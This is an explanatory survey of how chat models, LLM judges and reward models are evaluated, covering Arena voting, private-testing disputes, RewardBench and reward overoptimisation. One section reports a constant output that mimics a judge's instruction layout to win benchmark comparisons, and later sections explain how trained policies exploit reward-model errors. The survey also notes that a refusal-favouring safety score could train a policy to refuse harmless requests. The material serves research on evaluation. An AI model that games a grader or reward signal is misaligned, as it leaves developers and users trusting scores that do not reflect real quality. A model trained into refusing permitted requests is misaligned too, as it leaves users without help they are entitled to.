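Reply lengths weren't randomized, so the regression can't separate voters' taste for long replies from real benefits that come with length. LMSYS gives the example of replies that show their reasoning, which may be both longer and more often correct. Controlling for length would take away some of the credit they deserve. The correction can also miss other features that affect votes. After noticing that newer models had become more emotionally expressive, Arena built a version that also counts emojis and measures how positive the wording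 is. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), on a rival voting platform, adds loading time, since people may prefer whichever model answers faster.

None of these terms accounts for factual mistakes. Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so has an interest in doubting unpaid votes, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. That figure is hard to interpret because careful annotators also often disagree with one another. One of its examples is more persuasive than the percentage. Voters preferred a reply about *The Wizard of Oz* that made up a line of dialogue.

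### Private testing and the Llama 4 dispute

Developers can try unreleased models on Arena under code names. Singh and colleagues combined data on 2 million battles and found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the period before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Google had 10 between January and March. Each developer saw the scores of all its variants and chose which model to release, and the public saw only that model's score.

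Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when no variant is better than the others. Suppose a developer submits several copies of one model, and each copy's score is its true score plus a random error. If the standard error is 10 points, which corresponds to an interval of about ±20, the highest score will on average be about 6 points too high with two copies and about 20 points too high with 27.

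Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, an open model from Cohere. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who could publish only the 1069 would have gained 17 points from that noise.

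The size of the effect is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in its summary of private testing, but at about 50 points for twenty variants in its main text. LMArena pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, and that even this gain would disappear as new votes came in after release.

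Fresh votes remove luck, but they don't remove the advantage a model gets from suiting the voters. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Both versions had looked good on Cohere's internal measures. If voters really prefer one of them, it will keep its lead however many votes arrive. LMArena considers this a benefit, because the platform helps developers find their best models. Singh and colleagues consider it overfitting to one group of voters. Who is right depends on how closely those voters' choices match the needs of the model's eventual users, which neither side measured.

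Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the platform's data. Some prompts are reused, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. To test the effect of such data, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples coming from the arena. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts scored by an LLM judge, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so general knowledge did not improve. LMArena replied that the result does not apply to its own leaderboard, because no person voted. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but it does not explain why the gain appeared on arena prompts and not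 on the exam.

(Both sides had something at stake. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena makes its money by selling evaluations to model developers, among others.)

The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues called it an undisclosed policy, but LMArena said its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that every developer could use them. The platform also stressed that it published scores only for models that developers released. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by that answer because it didn't address developers testing dozens of models and publishing only the winner.

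A related dispute over Llama 4 had broken out weeks earlier. Meta had promoted the model with the arena score of a version labelled "experimental", which was not the one people could download. The platform said Meta should have made it clearer that this version had been customised to appeal to human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The platform publicly released more than 2,000 of the battles, added the downloadable version to the arena and tightened its policy. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast that the released model had no such tuning and ranked "further down" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Surge AI, the experimental version answered "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis, and never gave a straight answer.

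Arena has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025 it began marking a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough votes after release. If a model appears on the leaderboard before its official release, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Developers may still test several variants in private and withdraw any of them.

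### From MT-Bench to current LLM judges

Public voting is too slow for a developer who wants to compare dozens of versions of a model in an afternoon, so in 2023 researchers started using a strong language model as the judge. For MT-Bench, a test of 80 questions that each have a follow-up, GPT-4 either graded an answer out of ten or chose between two answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons when ties were left out, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Both figures are higher because leaving out ties removes many of the closest comparisons.

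AlpacaEval, from the same year, uses 805 prompts with no follow-ups. A judge compares each reply with one from a fixed reference model, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. Arena-Hard came later and works similarly, but with harder prompts taken from the arena.

Evaluators have since started giving judges narrower questions. Arena's leaderboard for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) includes a score for how reliably a model uses the command line. Until October 2026, Arena used simple rules to decide whether a failed command was the agent's fault, but these sometimes counted a correct test or an empty search as a failure. An LLM judge now looks at each command's purpose, outcome and cause of error. A person can check a sample of these decisions much more easily than a verdict on which of two essays is better.

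An LLM judge shows **position bias** if its choice changes when the two replies swap places. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs and Claude v1, an early Anthropic model, on 24%. The usual correction is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same reply wins both times.

**Length.** The same paper also tested judges on answers that contained a list, adding a reworded copy of the list to make each answer longer but no more informative. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) showed that a test could still be sensitive to length with GPT-4 as the judge. One model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be brief and 64.3% when it was told to be wordy.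 The paper's correction is a regression, much like style control, that predicts the win rate if both replies were equally long. It narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6% and raised the test's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The higher correlation is weaker support for the correction than it looks, because the arena did not yet control for style and its ranking still included the voters' own preference for length.

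**Self-preference.** A judge may favour its own replies, or those of closely related models. This is difficult to measure because a strong judge's replies may be better. Zheng and colleagues saw signs of it in GPT-4 and Claude v1 but did not have enough data to be sure. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) trained models to recognise their own summaries and found that the better the models became at this, the more they preferred those summaries. Using a panel of judges from different developers should reduce self-preference, but it can't correct a bias that all the judges share.

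LLM judges can give high scores to replies that ignore the prompt. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a program that returned the same text for every prompt. The text answered none of them, but it imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so the judge failed to separate the reply from the instructions. The program won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after length correction, and scored 83.0 out of 100 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The researchers did not need the tests' prompts to find wording that worked.

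An ordinary chat model is unlikely to produce such a text by accident, so the result doesn't imply that most published scores are fake. But it does show that correcting for length leaves a judge's other weaknesses in place. The risk is greater when developers use a judge's verdicts as the training reward, because training then pushes the model toward whatever the judge overrates.

### Why a judge can rank models well and single replies poorly

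LLM judges can put models in nearly the same order as human voters while often disagreeing with those voters about particular replies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, measured both on 16,038 arena votes from 6,120 people, covering 20 models. For accuracy, they counted how often a judge or reward model picked the reply that the voter had picked, leaving out ties. For ranking, they let it decide every battle, ranked the 20 models by the results, and compared this with the human ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Their benchmark, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, includes these results on hard prompts:

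| What chose between the replies | Accuracy on single pairs | Rank correlation, 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Several LLM judges combined | 68.6% | 0.965 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 67.7% | 0.962 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model | 56.6% | 0.955 |
| "NaiveVerbosityModel" | 59.8% | 0.335 |

A correlation of 0.965 over 20 models means the judges rank a typical model about one and a half places from its human rank. Yet they disagreed with the voter on almost a third of the pairs.

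Averaging explains much of this. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 60% of comparisons, and a judge matches the human choice 68% of the time, with mistakes that have nothing to do with which model wrote the reply. The judge will then prefer A in

0.68 × 0.60 + 0.32 × 0.40 = 53.6%

of comparisons. The lead has shrunk from 10 points to 3.6, but A is still ahead. By the standard error used earlier, it takes about 100 human votes to establish A's lead and about 770 verdicts from the judge. Since the judge is cheap, the developer can just collect more of them.

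Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if the mistakes all favour the same model. Suppose B writes longer replies and the judge's bias towards length moves 5 points of the win rate from A to B. A now wins 48.6% of the time, and a million comparisons would only make the wrong order look more certain. This probably explains the odd last row of the table. NaiveVerbosityModel, which judges replies by length, agrees with voters on almost 60% of pairs, more than the Skywork reward model does. But judging by length consistently favours some models, and the resulting ranking is typically off by six or seven places.

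The Skywork result needs a further explanation, because purely random mistakes at 56.6% accuracy would shrink the gaps between models so much that noise would scramble the ranking. A scorer can also rank models well by generally favouring the stronger model's replies. If the stronger model in each pair wins 60% of the votes, a scorer that always chose it would rank the models perfectly. It would be right about 60% of the pairs and wrong whenever voters preferred the weaker model's reply.

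Both columns of the table measure how closely judges match human votes, which is different from how accurately they judge quality. In the small retest described earlier, people repeated their own choice only 68% of the time, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes are noise in the votes. The high correlations are also easier to get than they seem, because the 20 models ranged from GPT-4o to the much smaller Starling-LM-7B. A judge that can tell those two apart may still fail to tell apart two versions of one model, which is the comparison a developer usually needs. If a judge and the voters both overrate long replies, that shared preference also raises the correlation.

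Frick and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on human taste. Each pair of replies came from the same model, so the model's reputation could not help the judge, and an automatic check had found one reply correct and the other wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a judge, picked the correct answer in 86% of pairs on competition maths, 81% on general knowledge and 54% on short programming tasks, where guessing would give 50%. Newer judges may well do better, but a developer choosing between two programs in 2024 would have done much better by running the code than by using this judge.

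## What a reward model's accuracy measures

Developers compare reward models much as they compare LLM judges, by counting how often each one picks the right reply. To get that count, someone has to choose prompts, collect replies, decide which reply is right and average the results. Each of these decisions can change the same reward model's score by several points.

*RewardBench* (2024), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was an early public test of reward model accuracy. It has 2,985 prompts with two replies each, covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The paper describes pairs in which one reply is worse for a subtle but verifiable reason, such as a bug or a false statement.

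The test soon became too easy. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) noted that the best reward models scored 95% or more by March 2025. At that level, only about 150 prompts are left to distinguish the best models, and some of those may be mislabeled.

### How RewardBench 2 arrives at its score

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of them are previously unreleased requests that real people typed to a chatbot. The last column shows the scores of the top model in the paper's 2026 version, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

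| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers decided which reply was right | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two LLMs had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked the instruction | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then a check by hand | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written rules, then a check by hand | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong replies answered an altered prompt | 98.4 |
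| Ties | 102 | People wrote and checked the answers | 81.2 |

"Right" means something different in each row. In the factuality domain, a false statement that both LLMs miss can end up in the answer key, although the researchers did spot-check examples. The safety domain combines one reply that refuses with three that comply. In the printed example, someone asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the refusal is the right reply. If the refusal is right throughout, a reward model that always favoured refusals would get a perfect score, and training on it could produce a policy that refuses harmless requests, such as how to stop a Linux process.

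Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, partly because RewardBench 2 compares the right reply with three wrong ones instead of one. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 93.1% on RewardBench, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), and 73.1% on RewardBench 2. If it beat each wrong reply 93.1% of the time, independently, it would beat all three 0.931³ = 81% of the time, so the format could account for up to 12 of the 20 points. The true share is probably smaller, because a reward model that underrates the right reply will often rank it below several wrong ones at once.

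The Ties domain covers questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether every right answer beats every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored right answers. Suppose a reward model gives red 2.0, green 1.6 and brown 1.5. Both right answers beat the wrong one, but the gap between red and green is 0.4, while the gap between green and brown is only 0.1. Training a policy on those scores would push it to favor "red" over "green" more strongly than "green" over "brown".

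The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. This weighting can change which model ranks higher. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scores 79.5 overall, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 78.4. If every prompt counted equally, the Skywork model would lead, about 84.4 to 80.4.

The top score in the paper is 84.1, but this is probably no longer the record. Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects results from many sources, listed a top score of 92.1 in June 2026. Scores on such lists may not be comparable because researchers don't always run the same test. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports RewardBench 2 results without the Ties domain and sets aside 100 prompts from each of the other five domains to develop its method. That leaves 1,263 test prompts. Only 60 of them are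 about precise instructions, so a score near 50% in that domain has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

### What the percentage leaves out

Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, which can matter a lot in training. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's replies to some prompt contain an invented source, and two reward models wrongly score those replies above the rest, one by 0.1 and the other by 8. If their scores are otherwise the same, the two models have identical accuracy. But with β = 1, the formula given earlier for the best policy puts an invented source in 1.1% of replies under the first reward model and 97% under the second.

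Accuracy also doesn't measure how serious a mistake is. One RewardBench 2 prompt requires an emoji at the end of every sentence. Another is about the forms of cricket, and a wrong reply includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. Because the precise-instruction domain has fewer prompts than factuality, getting the emoji prompt wrong lowers a reward model's overall score about three times as much as getting the cricket prompt wrong.

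A test score also measures accuracy only on the kinds of replies in the test. In the Focus domain, for example, a user asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong replies discuss its effects on the environment or on public opinion. The top reward model is right on 98.4% of such prompts, but a modern chat model rarely answers the wrong question so obviously. Frick and colleagues object to such artificial errors because the errors a reward model has to recognise during training are different.

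Accuracy on pairs also doesn't directly measure how well a reward model finds the best of many replies, which is what a developer using best-of-N needs it to do. Fudan NLP Lab's *RMB*, a benchmark with 49 kinds of request and more than 18,000 pairs, therefore also includes longer lists of replies.

These tests don't cover some faults. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), for example, traces a reward model's values partly to the language model it started from. A developer can't see those values in an average score across maths, safety and instruction following.

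### The ceiling set by noisy labels

When the labels are people's choices, a good reward model can still have low measured accuracy. Suppose that in every pair most people prefer one of the replies, and that each recorded choice matches this majority preference with probability q. A reward model that always picks the majority's choice will match the recorded choice in a share q of the pairs. If q = 0.75, its measured accuracy is 75%, and further training on the majority preference won't raise it.

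Two independent raters agree when both match the majority or both depart from it:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 62.5%

So the perfect predictor agrees with the raters more often than they agree with one another, because comparing it with a rater involves only one noisy judgment instead of two.

For a reward model that matches the majority view in a share a of the pairs, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the raters' mistakes,

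measured accuracy = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

With q = 0.75, a reward model that agrees with the majority 90% of the time scores 70%, and one that agrees 80% of the time scores 65%, so the noise halves the gap between them, from 10 points to 5.

Lambert and Calandra give a range of 60 to 75% for the accuracy of early reward models. If q was 0.75, a model that scored 60% matched the majority view in 70% of pairs, and one that scored 75% matched it in every pair. q cannot be observed directly, but agreement between raters gives an estimate of it. When the two options are equally common, Cohen's kappa equals (2q − 1)². Zhang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, which implies a ceiling of 76%, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which implies 81%. The experts in the MT-Bench study agreed on 81% of comparisons without ties, which implies a ceiling of 89%. These conversions are rough, partly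 because the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 annotators also graded how strong their preferences were.

These ceilings are also likely to be too high, because the formula treats every pair as equally hard. Suppose half of the pairs have an obvious winner and people decide the other half by tossing a coin. Raters would agree 75% of the time, and the formula would turn that into a ceiling of 85%, but the best possible accuracy is only 75%.

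Researchers can raise the ceiling by collecting more labels for each comparison. If each rater is right with probability q = 0.75, the majority of three independent raters is right 84% of the time. A reward model could also exceed the ceiling if it were given the rater's identity, since some of the apparent noise comes from differences in raters' tastes.

### Human votes, checkable answers and a rule that only counts length

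Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, has separate datasets for what people like and what is correct. The preference dataset consists of the 16,038 arena votes that they also used to test LLM judges. Each pair has a vote from only one user, so the noise ceiling applies in full.

The other dataset has 2,555 prompts from five existing benchmarks on general knowledge, maths, science, programming and following instructions. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 32 replies from one of four chat models, for a total of 81,760, and automatically checked whether each reply was correct. They dropped most prompts on which nearly all replies were right or wrong. To measure accuracy, they drew five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect reply.

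Here is NaiveVerbosityModel, the rule that looks only at length, beside five reward models, with their RewardBench scores from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* and their PPE scores from Frick and colleagues:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Arena votes | Checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 62.4 | 61 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.2 | 59.3 | 61 |
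| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.8 | 60.6 | 61 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 61.0 | 63 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 89.4 | 59.1 | 64 |
| Length alone | – | 59.8 | 46 |

Length alone agreed with voters slightly more often than Nemotron, a reward model from Nvidia with 340 billion parameters. On checkable answers, where guessing gives 50%, it got 46%, and on programming only 31%, so the wrong programs were usually the longer ones. (The figures for arena votes cover all the prompts. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* labels the same table, including its rows for GPT-4o and the other judges, as hard prompts only. For the hard prompts, the paper gives 59.7% for length and 59.1% for Nemotron.)

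Nemotron had learned more than a preference for long replies. On the pairs where voters preferred the shorter reply, it was right 62.7% of the time, the best result of any reward model or judge in the comparison. Starling-RM-34B was right on only 39.2% of those pairs, even though it is more accurate than Nemotron on arena votes overall (62.9% to 59.3%). A developer choosing between the two by overall accuracy would have picked the one with a much stronger bias toward long replies.

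Newer reward models are much better at separating correctness from style. RM-Bench, a 2024 test, varies the style and length of correct and incorrect replies. In its hard pairs, the incorrect reply has the more elaborate style. In scores collected in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 got 88.9% on the easy pairs and 42.1% on the hard ones, which is worse than chance. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, a much smaller model trained with 40 million preference pairs, got 97.6% and 93.5%. Wizwand also lists a score of 79.8% for the smaller model on PPE's human votes, well above the 68.6% that the best combination of LLM judges reached in 2024. If that figure is correct, either the votes are more predictable than the MultiPref annotations, or the model's training data resembled the test.

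Ignoring style isn't always right, though, because users sometimes ask for a particular one. *RMGAP* (2026) tests this with four replies in different styles and four prompts, each suited to a different reply. For a question about armed robbery, a terse, formal reply suits a request for a legal definition, and a chatty one suits a talk for teenagers. A reward model that always gave the same reply the highest score would be right for only one of the four prompts. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2 and 92.8 on RM-Bench, but 68.0 on RMGAP. The version based on Qwen3-8B scored lower on the first two benchmarks but reached 70.0 on RMGAP.

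### Rewording the same replies

A good reward model should keep its preference between two replies if their meaning stays the same. Wu and colleagues tested this by changing RewardBench's prompts and replies in 28 ways. Some changes were paraphrases, such as turning "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" into "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea". Others added typing errors, extra spaces or quotation marks. All ten of the reward models tested, which were among the top models on RewardBench, lost accuracy, and in many cases their accuracy fell below chance under the harsher changes.

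One of the changes exposed a flaw in RewardBench's maths pairs. The correct reply always put its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong reply always put it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model could do well by preferring boxes. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%.

The models' ranking also changed. Among the seven that output a score directly, the most accurate model on the original test lost first place on 18 of the 28 altered versions.

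Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward models and reported how paraphrasing alone affected the standard one. Its accuracy fell by 5.0 points on chat, 6.6 on harder chat, 11.8 on safety and 4.9 on reasoning. These figures are net changes. If 9% of choices go from right to wrong and 4% go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 5 points even though 13% of choices have changed.

The paraphrases may have changed the meaning. Wu and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to write them and checked them only on a small scale. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase replies, and the researchers judged 39 out of 40 to be faithful. The exception came from a question with a unique answer, such as the name of a country. If Llama's paraphrases were about as faithful, the unfaithful ones would explain only a small part of the losses.

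*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports contradictory choices of the same kind, and the problem extends beyond text. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), general-purpose models judged from recordings whether a robot had done its task. When the researchers reworded the instruction, some models switched their verdict between success and failure on more than half of the recordings. Models trained specifically to score robots were much more consistent.

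Wu and colleagues had some success with a remedy. They trained a reward model to predict human scores while also penalising any difference between its scores for a reply and for a paraphrase of it:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

Here s is the human score, y′ is the paraphrase and α sets the size of the penalty. On harder chat, the average loss of accuracy across all the changes fell from 16.6 points to 8.7. On the original RewardBench, the new model was less accurate than the standard one in all four categories, for instance 66.4% against 70.6% on harder chat. A developer who looked only at those scores would have rejected the new model, even though it was more accurate on the altered test in every category except safety.

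### When the test leaks into training

A reward model can also score well because its training data included the test prompts. Skywork's developers found 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts and removed them for version 0.2, leaving about 80,000 pairs (*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, 2026).

It is less clear how much the overlap helped. In the RewardBench ranking of September 2025, reproduced in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, the cleaned version of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model ranked fourth and the original sixth. If the original's score came mainly from memorised prompts, it should have ranked above the cleaned version, unless something else improved between the two versions.

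Developers can also fit a benchmark without training on its prompts, by keeping whichever data and settings raise the score. Malik and colleagues saw possible signs of this. Scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.97 among 17 reward models they trained themselves, but were less closely related among models from other developers, who had had time to tune for the older benchmark.

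Another kind of overlap affects claims about what accuracy predicts. RewardBench took many of its chat prompts from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and PPE took its checkable questions from tests such as MATH and IFEval. Developers also use these tests to evaluate finished chat models. If a reward model and the policy trained with it both do well on MATH, the shared questions may partly explain the match. Malik and colleagues therefore checked their prompts against 20 common evaluations and made sure none overlapped. This protects comparisons with those evaluations, but the prompts are now public, so developers may train future reward models on them. Frick and colleagues can replace their human votes with new ones from the arena at any time, which is harder to do with a fixed set of questions and hand-checked answers.

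## How training against a reward model separates its score from quality

A reward model's accuracy measures how well it ranks existing replies, but training changes the policy's replies to get higher rewards. The reward may keep rising while quality stalls or falls. The reward may also differ so little among the policy's likely replies that the policy learns very slowly, even if the reward model ranks all of them correctly.

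When the reward rises but quality doesn't, this is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in the 1970s. Lambert's *Over Optimization* quotes its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's own point was that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Similarly, a reward may track quality well among the replies that people compared, then stop tracking it once developers train a policy to increase the reward.

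### How much of a measured gain is real

Even a reward model with no systematic faults can overstate progress. Suppose its score for a reply is

r = q + z

where q is the reply's true quality and z is random noise unrelated to q. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work through this case with both quantities normally distributed around zero. Replies with high scores tend to be both better and luckier than average. Using a result from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they show that a reply with score r has an expected quality of ρ² × r, where

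ρ² = var(q) / (var(q) + var(z))

and ρ is the correlation between score and quality. If best-of-N or training raises the average reward by one point, quality rises by ρ² points and the rest of the gain is luck.

The same ρ determines accuracy. Take two replies, and compare the difference in their quality with the difference in their scores. Both differences are normal with mean zero, and their correlation is again ρ. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. One can picture them as positions along two axes through the centre of a round cloud of points, with an angle of arccos(ρ) between the axes. The signs disagree only for points in two opposite wedges, each as wide as that angle, so the chance of a wrong ranking is arccos(ρ)/π, and

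accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Wen and colleagues evaluate the integral for accuracy numerically and get the same values. At 75% accuracy, arcsin(ρ) is π/4, so ρ² is 0.5 and half of the apparent gain is real. At 65% accuracy, only about a fifth of the apparent gain is real.

| Accuracy | Real share of the apparent gain (ρ²) | Gain compared with choosing by true quality (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
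| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 65% | 21% | 45% |
| 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

In the last column, a developer who uses best-of-N with a 65% accurate reward model gets 45% of the improvement a perfect judge of quality would get from the same replies. The reward model is therefore still useful, but the gain in its score isn't a reliable measure of how much quality improved.

Accuracy in this formula means how often the reward model picks the truly better response, not how often it agrees with noisy votes. In the earlier example of label noise, a reward model that agreed with 65% of votes agreed with the majority on 80% of pairs. With an accuracy of 80%, about two thirds of its gain would be real, compared with a fifth at 65%.

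Under these assumptions, quality keeps rising by the same fraction of the increase in reward, however far optimisation goes. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in their experiments, so they concluded that the noise must have had a different form or that some other kind of error was involved.

### Why systematic errors do more damage

If a reward model's errors are independent from one reply to the next, a policy that samples an overrated reply can become more likely to repeat it, but it can't learn which other replies are overrated. A systematic error, such as extra credit for every bullet point, also affects replies the policy has never written, so the policy can learn to use more bullet points across its replies.

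An invented example shows how bad this can get. Suppose quality depends only on length. It rises up to 300 words and then falls, and a reply of 600 words is as bad as an empty one. With L for length in hundreds of words, let

q = L(6 − L)/9

Quality rises with length up to 300 words, and all the replies in the preference data have between 50 and 200 words, so the longer reply is always better. The reward model fits a straight line through the two ends of that range, r = 0.11 + 0.39L, where L is length in hundreds of words, and ranks every test pair correctly. Developers then train a policy on it. At 300 words, the reward is 1.28 and quality peaks at 1. At 600 words, the reward has risen to 2.44, but quality has fallen back to 0.

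Gao and colleagues also use length to illustrate this kind of failure, having seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would prefer short ones. They follow a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who call a failure "regressional" when optimisation selects for noise in the measure and "extremal" when it goes outside the familiar range. The classification also covers features that correlate with quality but don't cause it, and policies that deliberately manipulate the measure. Gao and colleagues think extremal failures caused most of the decline they measured. They considered their models too weak for deliberate manipulation, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

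Wen and colleagues compared the noise calculation with real reward models. They trained ten on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each, then treated each model in turn as the true measure of quality and used the other nine as proxies. Under best-of-N, some pairs fell well off the predicted curve. Quality hardly dropped, however strongly they selected, when the true measure was the model trained on unflipped labels, but it dropped noticeably under nearly all the proxies when the true measwas a model trained with 15% of the labels flipped. The drop differed considerably between pairs with similar accuracy, so accuracy alone could not predict it.

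Quality does not always rise and then fall when a reward model is faulty. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that equals true quality plus a constant. Best-of-N can only help in this case, because the wrong scores still rank the replies correctly. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to the replies that optimisation favours.

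### Measuring the rise and fall

Plotting quality against optimisation requires knowing the true quality of a huge number of replies, and human ratings are too expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, and treated its score as the true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always preferring the reply with the higher gold score. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded the gold score along the way, shifting the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

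They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward followed one curve for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The number a describes how much the policy gains at first, and b how quickly the losses catch up. Both depend on the method and on the proxy. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the curve for reinforcement learning gives:

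| Distance d | KL divergence, nats | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5.0 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0.00 |

Gold reward peaks near d = 2.7, and by d = 7.4 the policy is no better than when it started. In general the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and the whole gain has gone at exp(a/b), which is always e times as far. The proxy reward keeps climbing all the while, eventually roughly in proportion to d. (The formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.)

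For best-of-N, nobody has to measure the KL divergence, because it depends only on N:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

If the policy always returned a reply from the top 1/N of its range, the divergence would be the logarithm of N. The best of N random draws is often a little below that top 1/N, and the second term subtracts the difference. With N = 16, the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. With N = 60,000, it is only about 10. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000, then used it to predict the results up to 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve to points already collected.

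Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same change in gold reward, both while gold reward was rising and while it was falling. A divergence of 10 nats can therefore be mild for reinforcement learning and extreme for best-of-N. The two methods looked more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in gold reward.

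With larger proxies, the gold reward peaked higher and declined more slowly. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Training on the same data four times made no difference, although training on four times as much data did. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, started out better and gained less from optimisation. It did not exploit the proxy more, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, but only these two policy sizes were compared.

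The experiments treat the gold reward model's labels as correct by definition, whereas human annotators may choose replies that only look good. The results therefore show how far a proxy departs from the gold model's labels, but don't include the additional error from any gap between human labels and what people want.

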